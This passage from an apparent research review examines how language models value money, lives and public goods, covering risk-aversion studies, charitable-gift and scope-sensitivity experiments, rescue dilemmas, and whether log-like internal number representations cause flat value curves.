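No single power curve fits the models in the table, because a power curve gives the same percentage shortfall at every scale. The logarithm of the prize also gives a constant shortfall, 13.4 percent. The logarithm of total wealth fits better because its predicted shortfall grows with the stakes. For someone with $100,000, it predicts almost no shortfall at $10, 6 percent at $100,000 and 13 percent at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices have roughly this shape. But log utility of wealth cannot explain why the Claude and Gemini models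 already gave up 5 to 10 percent at $10, unless they assumed a person with almost no money. It also cannot explain Sonnet's 24 percent shortfall, because it predicts at most 13.4 percent for these gambles.

These shortfalls may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a value curve, because Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two. They suggest that the models may have picked up people's growing caution at high stakes from their training text, or that safety training may have made them more careful when more is at stake. Fitted curves can also mislead when researchers extend them to new stakes. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that common statistical models combining such curves with random noise make the odd prediction that those who are most cautious at small stakes become the least cautious at large ones.

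The standard curves may not describe some models' choices. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the preferences of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct among gambles with the predictions of expected utility theory and of prospect theory with the 0.88 exponent. Neither theory reproduced the overall pattern.

A model's caution can also depend on whose money is at stake. With tokens that had no stated use, Moonshot's Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.6 guaranteed tokens when it chose for itself, but at only 7.8 when it chose for a person. Four of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested made no clear distinction between the two. The ratings of £12 were about the model's own imagined feelings, so they may not show how it would value the same sum for a user. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that assigning more wealth to GPT, Gemini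 and Llama models made their answers to an investor questionnaire more risk-tolerant. Log utility predicts this direction, but a questionnaire score does not show the shape of a model's utility curve.

Even a value curve measured well from a model's choices between lotteries may not predict the advice it gives. Fish and colleagues asked models for advice on personal dilemmas, such as whether to pay to retrain for a new career. Among the 29 models that answered consistently enough to include, choices between lotteries did not predict how risky the advice was, but answers to a survey about activities such as skydiving did.

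### Income against years of life

Researchers can measure how a model values money without using gambles by asking it to trade money against something else. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans pairs of fictional life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each character's household income and age at death varied randomly, as did details such as hardship at work.

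They then estimated how strongly choices depended on the logarithms of income and lifespan. This formula makes living 1 percent longer worth the same percentage increase in income, however rich or long-lived the character is. They assumed this formula without comparing it with others. Their data would also have made it hard to tell a logarithmic formula from a linear one, because the two differ little over narrow ranges. Ages at death ran from 60 to 90, where the midpoint is 75 on a linear scale and 73.5 on a logarithmic one, and the highest income within each story was only twice the lowest.

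The results are therefore exchange rates at typical incomes and lifespans. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it valued longevity, in terms of income, 44 percent more highly than people did, but this difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the gap grew to 126 percent and was statistically significant, but the model became slightly better at predicting which of two lives a person would choose. So a model can predict people's choices fairly well even if it trades one good against another at quite a different rate than they do.

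The team came closer to tracing a curve in a preliminary test. They held one story fixed, gave the other every combination of ten incomes and ten ages at death, and asked GPT-4o about each combination 50 times. The combinations at which the model was indifferent could show how much income it treated as equal in value to each further year of life, but the team used the test only to check that the choices were sensible. GPT-4o generally favoured higher incomes and longer lives, though for one of the three pairs of stories the pattern was too uneven to give a clear curve.

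## How models respond to more victims, larger public goods and more lives at stake

Marks and Vollberg found that language models' value curves are very flat when the models rate sums of money one at a time. The curves for lives could be different, because the diminishing value of money does not apply to lives. Researchers have used charity appeals, an environmental tax and rescue dilemmas to test how models respond to larger numbers.

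### Gifts of up to five dollars

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports ten experiments on charitable giving, with 51,955 usable answers from 16 models. In most of the experiments, the model read a prompt in which it had just earned 5 dollars for completing a survey and could give any part of it to Save the Children for famine relief in Africa. The model had to choose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5.

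One experiment set the number of children facing severe hunger at 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million. The average gift fell 28 percent, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million, or about 14 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of children. Some prompts added a comparison, for example that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. These comparisons raised gifts slightly at the two largest numbers, but gifts still fell as the number of children grew.

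Raiyan reads this as psychophysical numbing, partly because a logarithmic curve fits the gifts better than a straight line. But the logarithmic curve explains only 6 percent of the variation between gifts, and the straight line 2 percent. The comparison also puts the straight line at a disadvantage. On a linear scale, all the numbers up to 100,000 fall within about the first 3 percent of the range, so a straight line can do little more than separate 3 million children from the smaller groups. Psychophysical numbing also implies a value curve that flattens but keeps rising, whereas these gifts fell.

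Models also differed widely. The number of children explained 33 percent of the variation in Llama 3 70B's gifts but none in those of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B or Alibaba's Qwen3 235B.

The wording may have caused some of the decline. The plain one-child prompt described "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the example for 100,000 children named nobody, so comparing one child with many mixes the effect of number with the effect of identifying a victim. Gifts fell fairly evenly across the range, which suggests that the name explains only part of the fall. Fitting the curve without the one-child prompts would show how much it explains.

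The prompt also told models to answer "as a person would", so a model following it would imitate a human donor. The models' training data probably includes descriptions of the well-known experiments in which donors respond weakly to numbers. The gifts may therefore reflect predictions of human behavior rather than how the models would allocate aid themselves.

### Children in need and children helped

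A more basic problem is that the prompts gave the number of hungry children, not the number a gift would feed. If 5 dollars feeds one child for ten days whether 10 children are hungry or 3 million, a donor who values every child equally has no reason to give more in the larger famine. Raiyan describes Granite and Qwen3 235B as showing "total scale neglect", but giving the same amount each time could be the right response to these prompts.

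The decline is harder to defend. It resembles the result of the refugee-camp experiments, in which people valued the same aid less when it went to a larger camp. That effect is psychophysical numbing in the strict sense. A donor could still have a practical reason for giving less, such as a belief that a famine this large requires government action rather than small gifts.

The answer format also ruled out a proportional response. A donor who gave 5 dollars for 3 million children and scaled other gifts in proportion would give 17 cents for 100,000 children and less than a cent for 1,000. Because only whole dollars were allowed, the donor would have to answer 0 to every version except the one with 3 million children. The 5-dollar maximum can hide differences too. In another of Raiyan's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the full 5 dollars every time, so their answers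 could not show more concern for one group than for another.

A better test would be to state how many children a donation saves, or to ask how many a programme must save to deserve a given grant, as the human experiment with an imaginary foundation did. An early informal test of gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the first ChatGPT models, came closer to this because the money would solve a stated problem. The tester asked what percentage of its revenue a company should spend to fix something that made each affected employee lose a day of work a week. The model's answers rose more slowly than the share of employees affected, and stopped rising once that share passed 25 percent. This insensitivity disappeared when the tester asked all the questions in a single chat, just as models' ratings of money became more linear when several sums were presented together.

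Raiyan also compared one dangerously ill child with a group of eight. When the prompt described every child in detail, models gave an average of $3.60 for the one and $3.59 for the eight. When it gave no details, the single child received 20 cents more than the group. Raiyan calls the nearly equal gifts "perfect quantity neglect", but the prompts did not state what treatment would cost. If a dollar buys the same amount of medicine in both cases, equal gifts are reasonable. They would be a mistake if, as in the large human replication of this experiment, the same total could save either one child or all eight.

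### Named children and unnamed millions

Raiyan's basic experiment tested the identified-victim effect. Some prompts described a single child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Others gave statistics about millions of hungry people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. Models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 in response to the statistics, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Lee and Feeley found an average effect in humans equivalent to a d of about 0.10.

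The pooled figure conceals large differences between models, including some that gave more in response to the statistics:

| Model | Gift to named child | Gift after statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, no instruction tuning | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
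| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Raiyan concludes that instruction tuning amplifies the effect, because d rose from 0.47 in the base version of Llama 3 70B to 1.38 in the tuned version. But the gap itself grew only from 86 to 99 cents. d rose mostly because the tuned model's answers varied less, and d divides the gap by the standard deviation. The 5-dollar limit may have hidden a larger increase, since the tuned model was already giving the named child the full amount.

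The results for individual models also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. GPT-5.2 gave the named child 40 cents more at temperature 0 but a dollar less at 0.7. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B shifted in the other direction, from slightly favouring the unnamed victims to giving the named child $2.20 more. It is therefore risky to label a model sympathetic or impartial based on its overall average.

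Besides naming a victim, the prompts about Rokia stated that any donation would go to her and change her life for the better. The statistical prompts described the need without explaining what a gift would achieve, so a donor who cares only about results could prefer to give to Rokia.

### Step-by-step reasoning

In another experiment, Raiyan asked models to reason before giving, and varied what they had to think about.

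| Instruction | Gift to named child | Gift after statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian reasoning | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary reasoning nearly tripled the effect, entirely by raising gifts to the named child. This is surprising because the instruction told models to consider how many people they could help and how to use charitable dollars most effectively. Raiyan suggests that models write a series of sympathetic sentences, each strengthening the next, but did not check this against the models' reasoning. Another possible explanation is that models had to think about the impact of their donation, and only Rokia's prompt promised a definite one.

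The utilitarian instruction told models to think about lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare. It removed the effect, mainly by raising donations by 40 cents when models had read the statistics. This shows that models can apply this standard when a prompt supplies it, but not that they would arrive at it through their own reasoning.

Reading a short account of how people favour identifiable victims did not reduce the bias in models, which gave the named child as much as before and cut their other gifts by 18 cents. The bias was smaller when models first solved arithmetic problems than when they first answered questions about feelings. Gifts to the named child averaged $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the questions, while gifts to the unnamed victims barely changed.

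Raiyan also had models divide the $5 between Rokia and a general fund for a food crisis affecting millions. On average, the models gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. They did not favour the larger group even when they saw both options together. This does not show that models undervalue large numbers of lives, because a dollar given to the fund might help no more children than a dollar given to Rokia, however many are in need.

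### A tax for cleaner rivers

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) avoided this difficulty by varying the amount of a good that a policy would deliver. They adapted a published survey in which households in the Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins voted on taxes to improve water quality. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI advised a family of four on whether to vote yes or no.

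The adviser role matters because people are entitled to unusual preferences. A householder who offers less for more clean water may have such preferences or find the question hard, but an adviser who recommends that a family pay less for a policy that delivers everything another policy does, and more, has made a mistake.

The survey rated water on six levels, from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). A policy could improve every area by one level, bring all the worse areas up to Level 3, or bring them up to Level 2. It could apply to the family's local watershed, to a watershed of the same size elsewhere, or to the whole study region, which included their home and was about 25 times as large. Alexander and Kling asked about all nine combinations at ten annual taxes from 20 to 3,000 dollars and three household incomes, and collected ten answers to each question. They valued each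 policy at the lowest tax at which fewer than half the answers were yes.

Some models' recommendations hardly changed with price. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended yes all 600 times, even when a family earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year in tax for five years. GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87 percent of the time at the same tax. A scope test is of little use for such a model, because its answers can't be used to estimate how much it values a policy. The researchers always listed "No" first, so a bias towards one position or towards agreeing may be part of why the answers changed so little.

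Raising water to at least Level 2 achieves everything that raising it to Level 3 does, and more, so it should be worth at least as much. Every comparison passed this test except one from Haiku, and that failure was small enough to be chance. But the test was lenient, because the taxes stopped at $3,000 and many comparisons passed automatically when the better policy was worth more than that.

The geographical test separated the models better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5 valued raising water to Level 3 at $1,620 a year for the local watershed and $919 for the whole region. This could happen if the model judged a typical place in the region, far from the family's home, instead of adding up the benefits. GPT-4o's failures were not statistically significant. The two newest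 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

### Passing without valuing in proportion

These are weak scope tests, so a model can pass even if it values the larger good only one dollar more. The estimates for improving water by one level show how little a model has to respond. They come from a curve fitted to all the votes at an income of 75,000 dollars:

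| Adviser or respondent | Local watershed | Other watershed | Whole region | Region divided by local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | $3,156 | $936 | $2,524 | 0.80 |
| People in the original survey | $316 | $165 | $300 | 0.95 |

Sonnet 5 and Terra valued the region only 27 percent more than the local watershed, although the region is about 25 times as large. That corresponds to a compression exponent of about 0.07. For the other two improvements, Sonnet 5's estimates were slightly lower for the region, but the difference was within the margin of error. People did not offer detectably more for the region either.

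A family will mostly use the rivers near its home, so it has good reasons not to value water in proportion to its area. Sonnet 5's values reflect this, with the other watershed at 462 dollars, well below the local one. But if each of the remaining 24 watersheds in the region were worth that much, the region would be worth about 12,200 dollars a year, not the 1,463 dollars that Sonnet 5 gave.

Even this gap does not prove that the model made a mistake. After paying to clean up one distant watershed, a family might care less about the next and would have less money left. To pass the strong scope test, Sonnet 5 would have to value the rest of the region, for a family that had already paid for its own watershed, at about 308 dollars, the difference between its two values. Alexander and Kling did not test this.

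They also warn that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income, reduced for distant places. The models' values partly support this suspicion. Between incomes of 35,000 and 75,000 dollars, Sonnet 5's and Terra's values rose by 1.0 to 2.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, while people's usually rise by well under 1 percent. Sonnet 5's values were also about four times as high as those of people in the survey, and Terra's were about six times as high. These differences don't show that the models are wrong, but they do show that a model can pass a coherence test and still value a policy very differently from people.

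The question's format also changed the older models' answers. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax, Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, though it had voted for taxes of $3,000 at a lower income. Letting it reason first multiplied its answers by 2.8. Changes this large make it hard to draw a single value curve for a model, even when the good and its amount stay the same.

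### Lives saved against lives lost

Rescue dilemmas state how many people each choice would save, so the number of people in need isn't confused with the number helped. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept both text and images. In nine dilemmas, acting would save some people but sacrifice others. The researchers varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed across seven values, from 1:10 to 10:1, and kept details such as race fixed.

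With text, most models acted more often as the number of people saved for each person sacrificed rose. Llama 3.2 90B, for example, acted about 10 percent of the time when this would save one person for every ten sacrificed, and 60 percent of the time when it would save ten for every one. With images, it acted 30 to 35 percent of the time at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model, seldom acted in response to text but nearly always did in response to images, whatever the numbers.

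Misreading does not seem to explain the difference, because the models could transcribe the dilemmas written in the images with more than 95 percent accuracy. When they first described the image in words and then decided from that description, their choices mostly followed the pattern for text. Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something like quick intuition, or that developers have concentrated safety training on text. The loss of sensitivity is not inevitable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent across formats. However, Gemini refused to answer many text questions but almost no image questions, which makes its choices in the two formats harder to compare.

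A rising curve in such an experiment shows that a model's choices depend on the numbers, but it is weak evidence of how much the model values each additional life. A model may decline to act even at 10:1 because it gives weight to avoiding harm, even if it values ten lives far more than one. Treating all choices with the same ratio as equivalent also discards a useful comparison between small and large groups. The table shows how often a model would save the larger group under four combinations of value curve and random noise, each set so that the model saves two people over one 69 percent of the time.

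| Value and noise | 2 against 1 | 4 against 2 | 20 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional value, constant noise | 69% | 84% | almost 100% |
| Square-root value, constant noise | 69% | 76% | 94% |
| Logarithmic value, constant noise | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Proportional value, noise that grows with the numbers | 69% | 69% | 69% |

As in the exchange-rate studies, a model that treated 2 against 1 the same as 4 against 2 could have a logarithmic or proportional value curve, or it could be following a rule based on the ratio without valuing each group separately. Scaling both groups equally would therefore provide information about the curve only if the model's choices changed.

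### Other dilemmas with different numbers of victims

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must spare one of two groups, each with one to five people. Half of the dilemmas had groups of different sizes, such as one person against two or one against five. The study's main measure of choices is how often a model saves the larger group, which counts saving two people over one the same as saving five over one. Comparing those two cases would show whether the models' preference for the larger group strengthens with the number of lives.

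The team also classified the reasons that models gave. When the groups differed in size, every model referred more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, and less to duties and principles than when the groups were equal. Models cited consequences more often when they explained a choice afterwards than when they reasoned before making it, so an explanation may not reveal what drove the choice.

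*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 self-driving-car scenarios but recorded group size only as "more" or "fewer" people, so it too measures the direction of a preference but not its strength.

Keeping one group fixed while changing the other gives somewhat more information. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) includes dilemmas in which diverting a trolley saves five people but kills either one or four. In the version with one victim, 73 percent of 15.3 million human votes were for diverting it. Whether a model values lives proportionally or logarithmically, its preference for diverting the trolley should be weaker when there are four victims. The advantage of diverting it falls from four lives to one on a proportional scale, and from 1.61 to 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale gives the larger relative drop, but to detect the difference,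 a researcher would first have to work out how noisy the model's choices are and how reluctant it is to act.

When a model almost always chooses the same option, changing the numbers doesn't show how much it values each additional life. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked models to choose between saving one human and saving several dogs or pigs. The models nearly always saved the human, more consistently than 224 American adults or 249 children aged 5 to 9. They may value additional animals very little, or they may follow a rule that humans come first. To tell which, researchers would need to find a number of animals at which the models switch, or ask them to choose between different numbers of animals with no human involved.

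Models can also change their choices when the number of people stays the same. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking moral rules. Some versions spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, for example by adding that it would "prevent greater loss of life", but kept the actions, the number of people and the main outcomes fixed. These additions typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. A prompt that mentions more victims may therefore change a model's choice by drawing attention to the outcome, even if the model places little value on each additional life.

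## Whether the internal arrangement causes the judgements

If log-like number geometry causes scope insensitivity, one equation should describe a model's judgements. Let s(n) be the position of the number n on the model's internal number axis and V(n) the value the model gives to n lives or pounds. The claim is that

V(n) = c + k × s(n), where s(n) is roughly log₁₀ n

The constants c and k may depend on the good and the answer format, but not on n. With c = 0 and k = $1 million, 10 lives are worth $1 million and 1,000 lives are worth $3 million. The scope-insensitive adviser gave the health ministry these same answers. Because the claim is causal, it also implies that a model with an evenly spaced axis would value lives in proportion to their number.

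### Four rival explanations

A model could have learned flat valuations from the way people write about large death tolls. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 mentions of deaths in the New York Times, other online news and Reddit comments. They scored each text by the average pleasantness of its words, leaving out the numbers and the phrases about death. In both news collections, the most negative texts mentioned 10 to 99 deaths, and texts mentioning 1,000 or more were markedly less negative. Reddit comments did not become less negative in this way, but in all three collections, words linked to fear and anger were rarer at 1,000 or more deaths than at one to nine. Tone is an indirect measure of how much the writers cared, because news stories about very large tolls may contain more history and policy.

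The geometric account cannot explain why gifts in Raiyan's donation experiment shrank as the number of hungry children grew. If k is positive, a value read off a rising axis never falls as the number grows. Imitation can explain the pattern, since a model that had learned the tone of news reports might behave this way. However, the numbers in the experiment described need, not the effect of a gift.

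The limits of the answer scale could also flatten the ratings. In Marks and Vollberg's rating task, where the maximum was 50, Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about 50 on average, so it had no room to rate larger wins higher. It rated losses of the same size at only about −26, so the limit cannot explain why the curve for losses also flattens.

Noise that grows with the number n would affect choices more than it would affect average ratings. In studies that infer values from choices, this noise can make values that are proportional to n look logarithmic. The hidden states of three small models have roughly this kind of noise. As n increases, the spread of the hidden states shrinks slightly along the log-like axis, but when converted back to plain numbers, the spread grows as n to a power between about 0.6 and 0.8.

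In people, noise may also flatten the average response. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* describes earlier work in which people with noisier representations of payoffs in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, relied more on their prior expectations and were more averse to risk. The same reliance on prior expectations pulls answers towards the middle in number-line tasks. Noise can also hide a model's values. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested open models with and without emotional steering. Those that did not reason before answering often gambled at nearly the same rate however far the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount, so their choices provide little evidence about the shape of the value curve.

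Finally, the flatness could be a stylistic habit learned in instruction tuning or other later training. A model that has learned to respond enthusiastically to every win or rescue has little room to respond more strongly to larger ones. This explanation makes few firm predictions, because the effect of changing the format would depend on exactly what the model learned.

The table compares the explanations. "Flat" means a strongly compressed value curve and "straight" a nearly proportional one.

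| Condition | Log-like axis | Imitation | Bounded scale | Growing noise | Later training | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several quantities at once | Flat | Straighter, as in people | Straighter | Average straight throughout | Unclear | Marks and Vollberg found nearly straight ratings of money in two models |
| Reasoning first | Flat unless the model calculates | Depends on the reasoning imitated | Little change | More consistent choices | Unclear | Reasoning models chose more rationally in *Sparks of Rationality*, which did not vary lives |
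| Open answer scale | Flat | Flat, as in the bird survey | Straight | Average straight | Unclear | Claude Sonnet 5's dollar values for cleaner rivers were flat, but distance from home may explain this |
| Lotteries | Even chance of 10 or 1,000 equals a sure 100 | Human-like caution | Follows expected number | Follows expected number, with errors | Perhaps more caution | GPT-5 nano followed expected value for small sums, and the lotteries tested so far did not vary lives |
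| No later training | Flat | Flat | Flat | Average straight | Straight | Marks and Vollberg's one base model gave very flat ratings |

The base model's results are evidence against later training being the only cause, but they do not show whether the judgements come from the log-like axis, imitation or a bounded scale. Noise that grows with the size of the number explains the choices better than it explains the ratings, unless it also pulls the average ratings towards a middle value. Comparing sums rated alone with the same sums rated together is the most informative test, because the numbers stay the same while the log-like axis and the other explanations predict different results.

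### The same sums on two different curves

GPT-5 nano's ratings of wins had a compression exponent of 0.16 when it rated the sums one at a time and 0.98 when it rated the same sums together. On a logarithmic axis, where a sum x has position s = ln x, a rating that grows as x^b grows as e^(bs). Between £1 and £12, e^(0.16s) rises by half, while e^(0.98s) rises more than elevenfold. So either the axis or the way the model converts position into value must have changed between the two conditions.

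GPT-5 nano's straight line came partly from copying the amounts, but Kimi K2.5's exponent made a similar jump, and both models' curves partly straightened when the models could see their earlier ratings. Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models work out a value when asked rather than retrieving it from a fixed stored function.

A defender of the geometric account could reply that the other sums changed the axis itself. Marks and Vollberg did not examine hidden states, so their results cannot rule this out. Hu and colleagues found that the spacing of numbers in Qwen2.5-Math differed between sentences about "bigger" and "lower" numbers, so context can affect geometry. Cacioli found almost the same geometry across five carrier sentences (average consistency of 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those sentences were all neutral and none required a valuation.

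A model's attention draws only on earlier positions, which limits this reply. In a list of 40 outcomes, the hidden state at the first sum cannot depend on the other 39. If the first sum's rating still lies on the straight line, the comparison with the other outcomes must have affected that rating later, where the model writes its answers. There the model could have built a new, more even arrangement of the sums or converted the old one into ratings differently. When earlier ratings are in view, they come before the new sum and could change its hidden state directly. Measuring the geometry at both the sums and the answers would distinguish these possibilities.

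### Why a log-like code does not fix a value

A logarithm loses no information if the positions are exact, because raising 10 to the power of the position recovers the number. Later layers would need only an approximation. Let p = log₁₀ n, and consider

output = 10 + 90 × (p − 1) + 810 × max(0, p − 2)

This gives exactly 10, 100 and 1,000 for those three numbers. It needs a single unit that stays at zero until p passes 2, an operation neural networks do easily. It is less accurate between the three points. For example, it gives 55 where the true value is about 32, but a few more units would reduce the error.

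When a model converts a position on a log-like axis back into a number, constant noise in the position becomes noise that grows with the number. If the position is off by 0.01, the number is off by 2.3 percent, which is 0.23 lives at 10 lives and 23 lives at 1,000. A model with such an axis could therefore value lives in proportion to their number on average and still make choices that look logarithmic, with the axis contributing only the noise.

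A model with log-like spacing can still do exact arithmetic, so the spacing need not limit its answers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in which Cacioli measured log-like distances. The probes' accuracy in predicting the sum rose sharply from layer 16 and levelled off around layers 17 and 18. The sum's individual digits were also distinguishable in deeper layers. Cacioli found log-like spacing throughout layers 16 to 31, so the same layers contain both this spacing and information about the sum. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) argues that earlier probes had understated how precisely models represent numbers.

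These results do not prove that later layers expand the log-like axis. When a model adds, it may instead bypass the axis and work with digits, as in the circular patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. In either case, a compressed axis does not force compressed values. Cacioli similarly claims only that the distances between hidden states are log-compressed, not that the model encodes each number as a single logarithm.

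A model with evenly spaced number representations could also make scope-insensitive judgements if it learned from human writing that the thousandth death shocks readers less than the first.

### Geometry and valuations come from different models

Researchers have measured the spacing of numbers mostly in open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, whereas the flat curves for money come from systems such as GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, and those for lives mainly from GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues found number-tracking neurons in larger models, but these neurons do not show how those models space numbers. The neurons they found also depended on the method. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their activity, they found only those whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number. They found neurons that respond most strongly to a particular number only when they used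 a criterion that allowed for curves.

Llama 3 8B is one of the few models studied in both ways: Cacioli measured the geometry of its number representations, and Raiyan tested its donations. But in one of Raiyan's experiments it gave the maximum every time, so there is no curve that the geometry could explain. Even a correlation between stronger compression and flatter values has not been established, because that would require both measurements from the same model.

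### Moral, economic and grammatical value

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied how models represent value, testing whether they keep moral goodness separate from grammatical correctness and price. They wrote 17 descriptions of actions, from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they added an irrelevant object to each description, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and varied its price across four levels. Models rated the sentences on one kind of value at a time, from −10 to +10.

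People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. That model rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29. Moral content affected grammar ratings, but grammatical errors barely affected moral ratings. Moral content did not significantly affect the closed models' grammar ratings, but it did affect the price ratings of several of them.

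| Model | Correlation of price ratings with morality | Correlation of price ratings with log retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The price results are harder to interpret than the grammar results. Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices, not with people's estimates, so people might make some of the same mistakes. The scale also ran from near 0 dollars to more than 1 million. If a model used it proportionally, a 25-dollar watch would score just above −10 and a 7,500-dollar one −9.85. These scores are so close together that moral content may have influenced the ratings more than it would have on a scale in dollars.

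The team then computed a direction for each kind of value inside the open models by subtracting the average hidden state for bad examples from that for good ones. Sentences that scored higher on the moral direction also tended to score higher on the other two, but in the middle layers the correlation between morality and price turned negative. In Qwen2.5 7B, it went from 0.37 at an early layer to −0.80 at layer 17. Models without instruction tuning also showed the overlap, so later training cannot be its only source.

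Reversing the hidden state's component along the moral direction improved the other judgements. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and true prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. The researchers reversed the component because removing it had not reliably changed even the moral ratings. The experiment shows that this direction influences price judgements, but it does not show how the model would judge prices without any moral information.

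This suggests another way for a value curve to become flat. Saving 10 people and saving 1,000 are both very good deeds. If a model's price for a rescue partly reflects how good the deed is, the price may barely rise with the number of people saved, however the number axis is spaced. Cho and colleagues did not test this, because they did not vary the number of people affected or any other written quantity.

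### Experiments that alter hidden states during choices

No published experiment appears to have measured or shifted a model's internal arrangement of numbers while the model valued different numbers of lives or sums of money. Two studies come close by altering other quantities while a model makes a choice.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had models play a simulated slot machine that paid out three times the bet 30 percent of the time, so the average loss was 10 percent of the bet. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for directions in the hidden states that affect how much of its balance a model bets. They found one direction by taking the difference between the hidden states when a model bet unusually high and when it bet unusually low, given its balance and the round number. Adding this direction raised the bet in both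 models, and removing it lowered the bet by 4 to 5 percent of the balance. The direction that best predicted aggressive betting had no more effect than random directions.

They also found a direction that tracks how much money the model has left. Removing it from Gemma's hidden states raised the bet, so the representation of an amount can influence an economic choice. But they did not measure how far apart different balances lie along this direction, or whether equal shifts along it change the bet equally. The model was also betting from this balance rather than being asked to value it as a good.

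The choice of layer mattered here too, since altering layer 22 alone did not change the bets but altering six consecutive earlier layers did. Cacioli's weak patching effect at a late layer is therefore poor evidence that number geometry does not affect decisions.

In the other study, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points, but attached a stated amount of pain to choosing 3 or of pleasure to choosing 2. Probes trained on the hidden states predicted the stated intensity, from 1 to 10, fairly well, explaining up to 81 percent of the variation for pain and 87 percent for pleasure. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to.

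They then shifted the hidden state along the difference between pleasure and pain. At the main layer they tested, the largest shifts raised the model's preference for 2 over 3 from about 78 percent to 90 percent in one direction and lowered it to 42 percent in the other. Small shifts had almost no effect. More importantly, this direction changes the kind of feeling rather than its strength, and a test of magnitude would need a direction from mild to severe pain. The model also avoided 3 almost completely whenever pain was attached to it, so its choices varied too little with the pain's intensity to show much of a curve.

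### A direct test

A direct test would record the value curve and the hidden states from one open model on the same prompts. The researcher could prompt the model for the number of dollars a government should spend on a programme that saves n people, with no upper limit on the answer. The values of n should include numbers between powers of ten, such as 30 and 55, to separate a log-like axis from one that mainly reflects the number of digits. The programmes would be shown separately and then side by side. The test is feasible on large models, since Wu and colleagues steered models of up to 72 billion parameters, and storing a 32-billion-parameter model at lower precision to save memory barely changed the effect.

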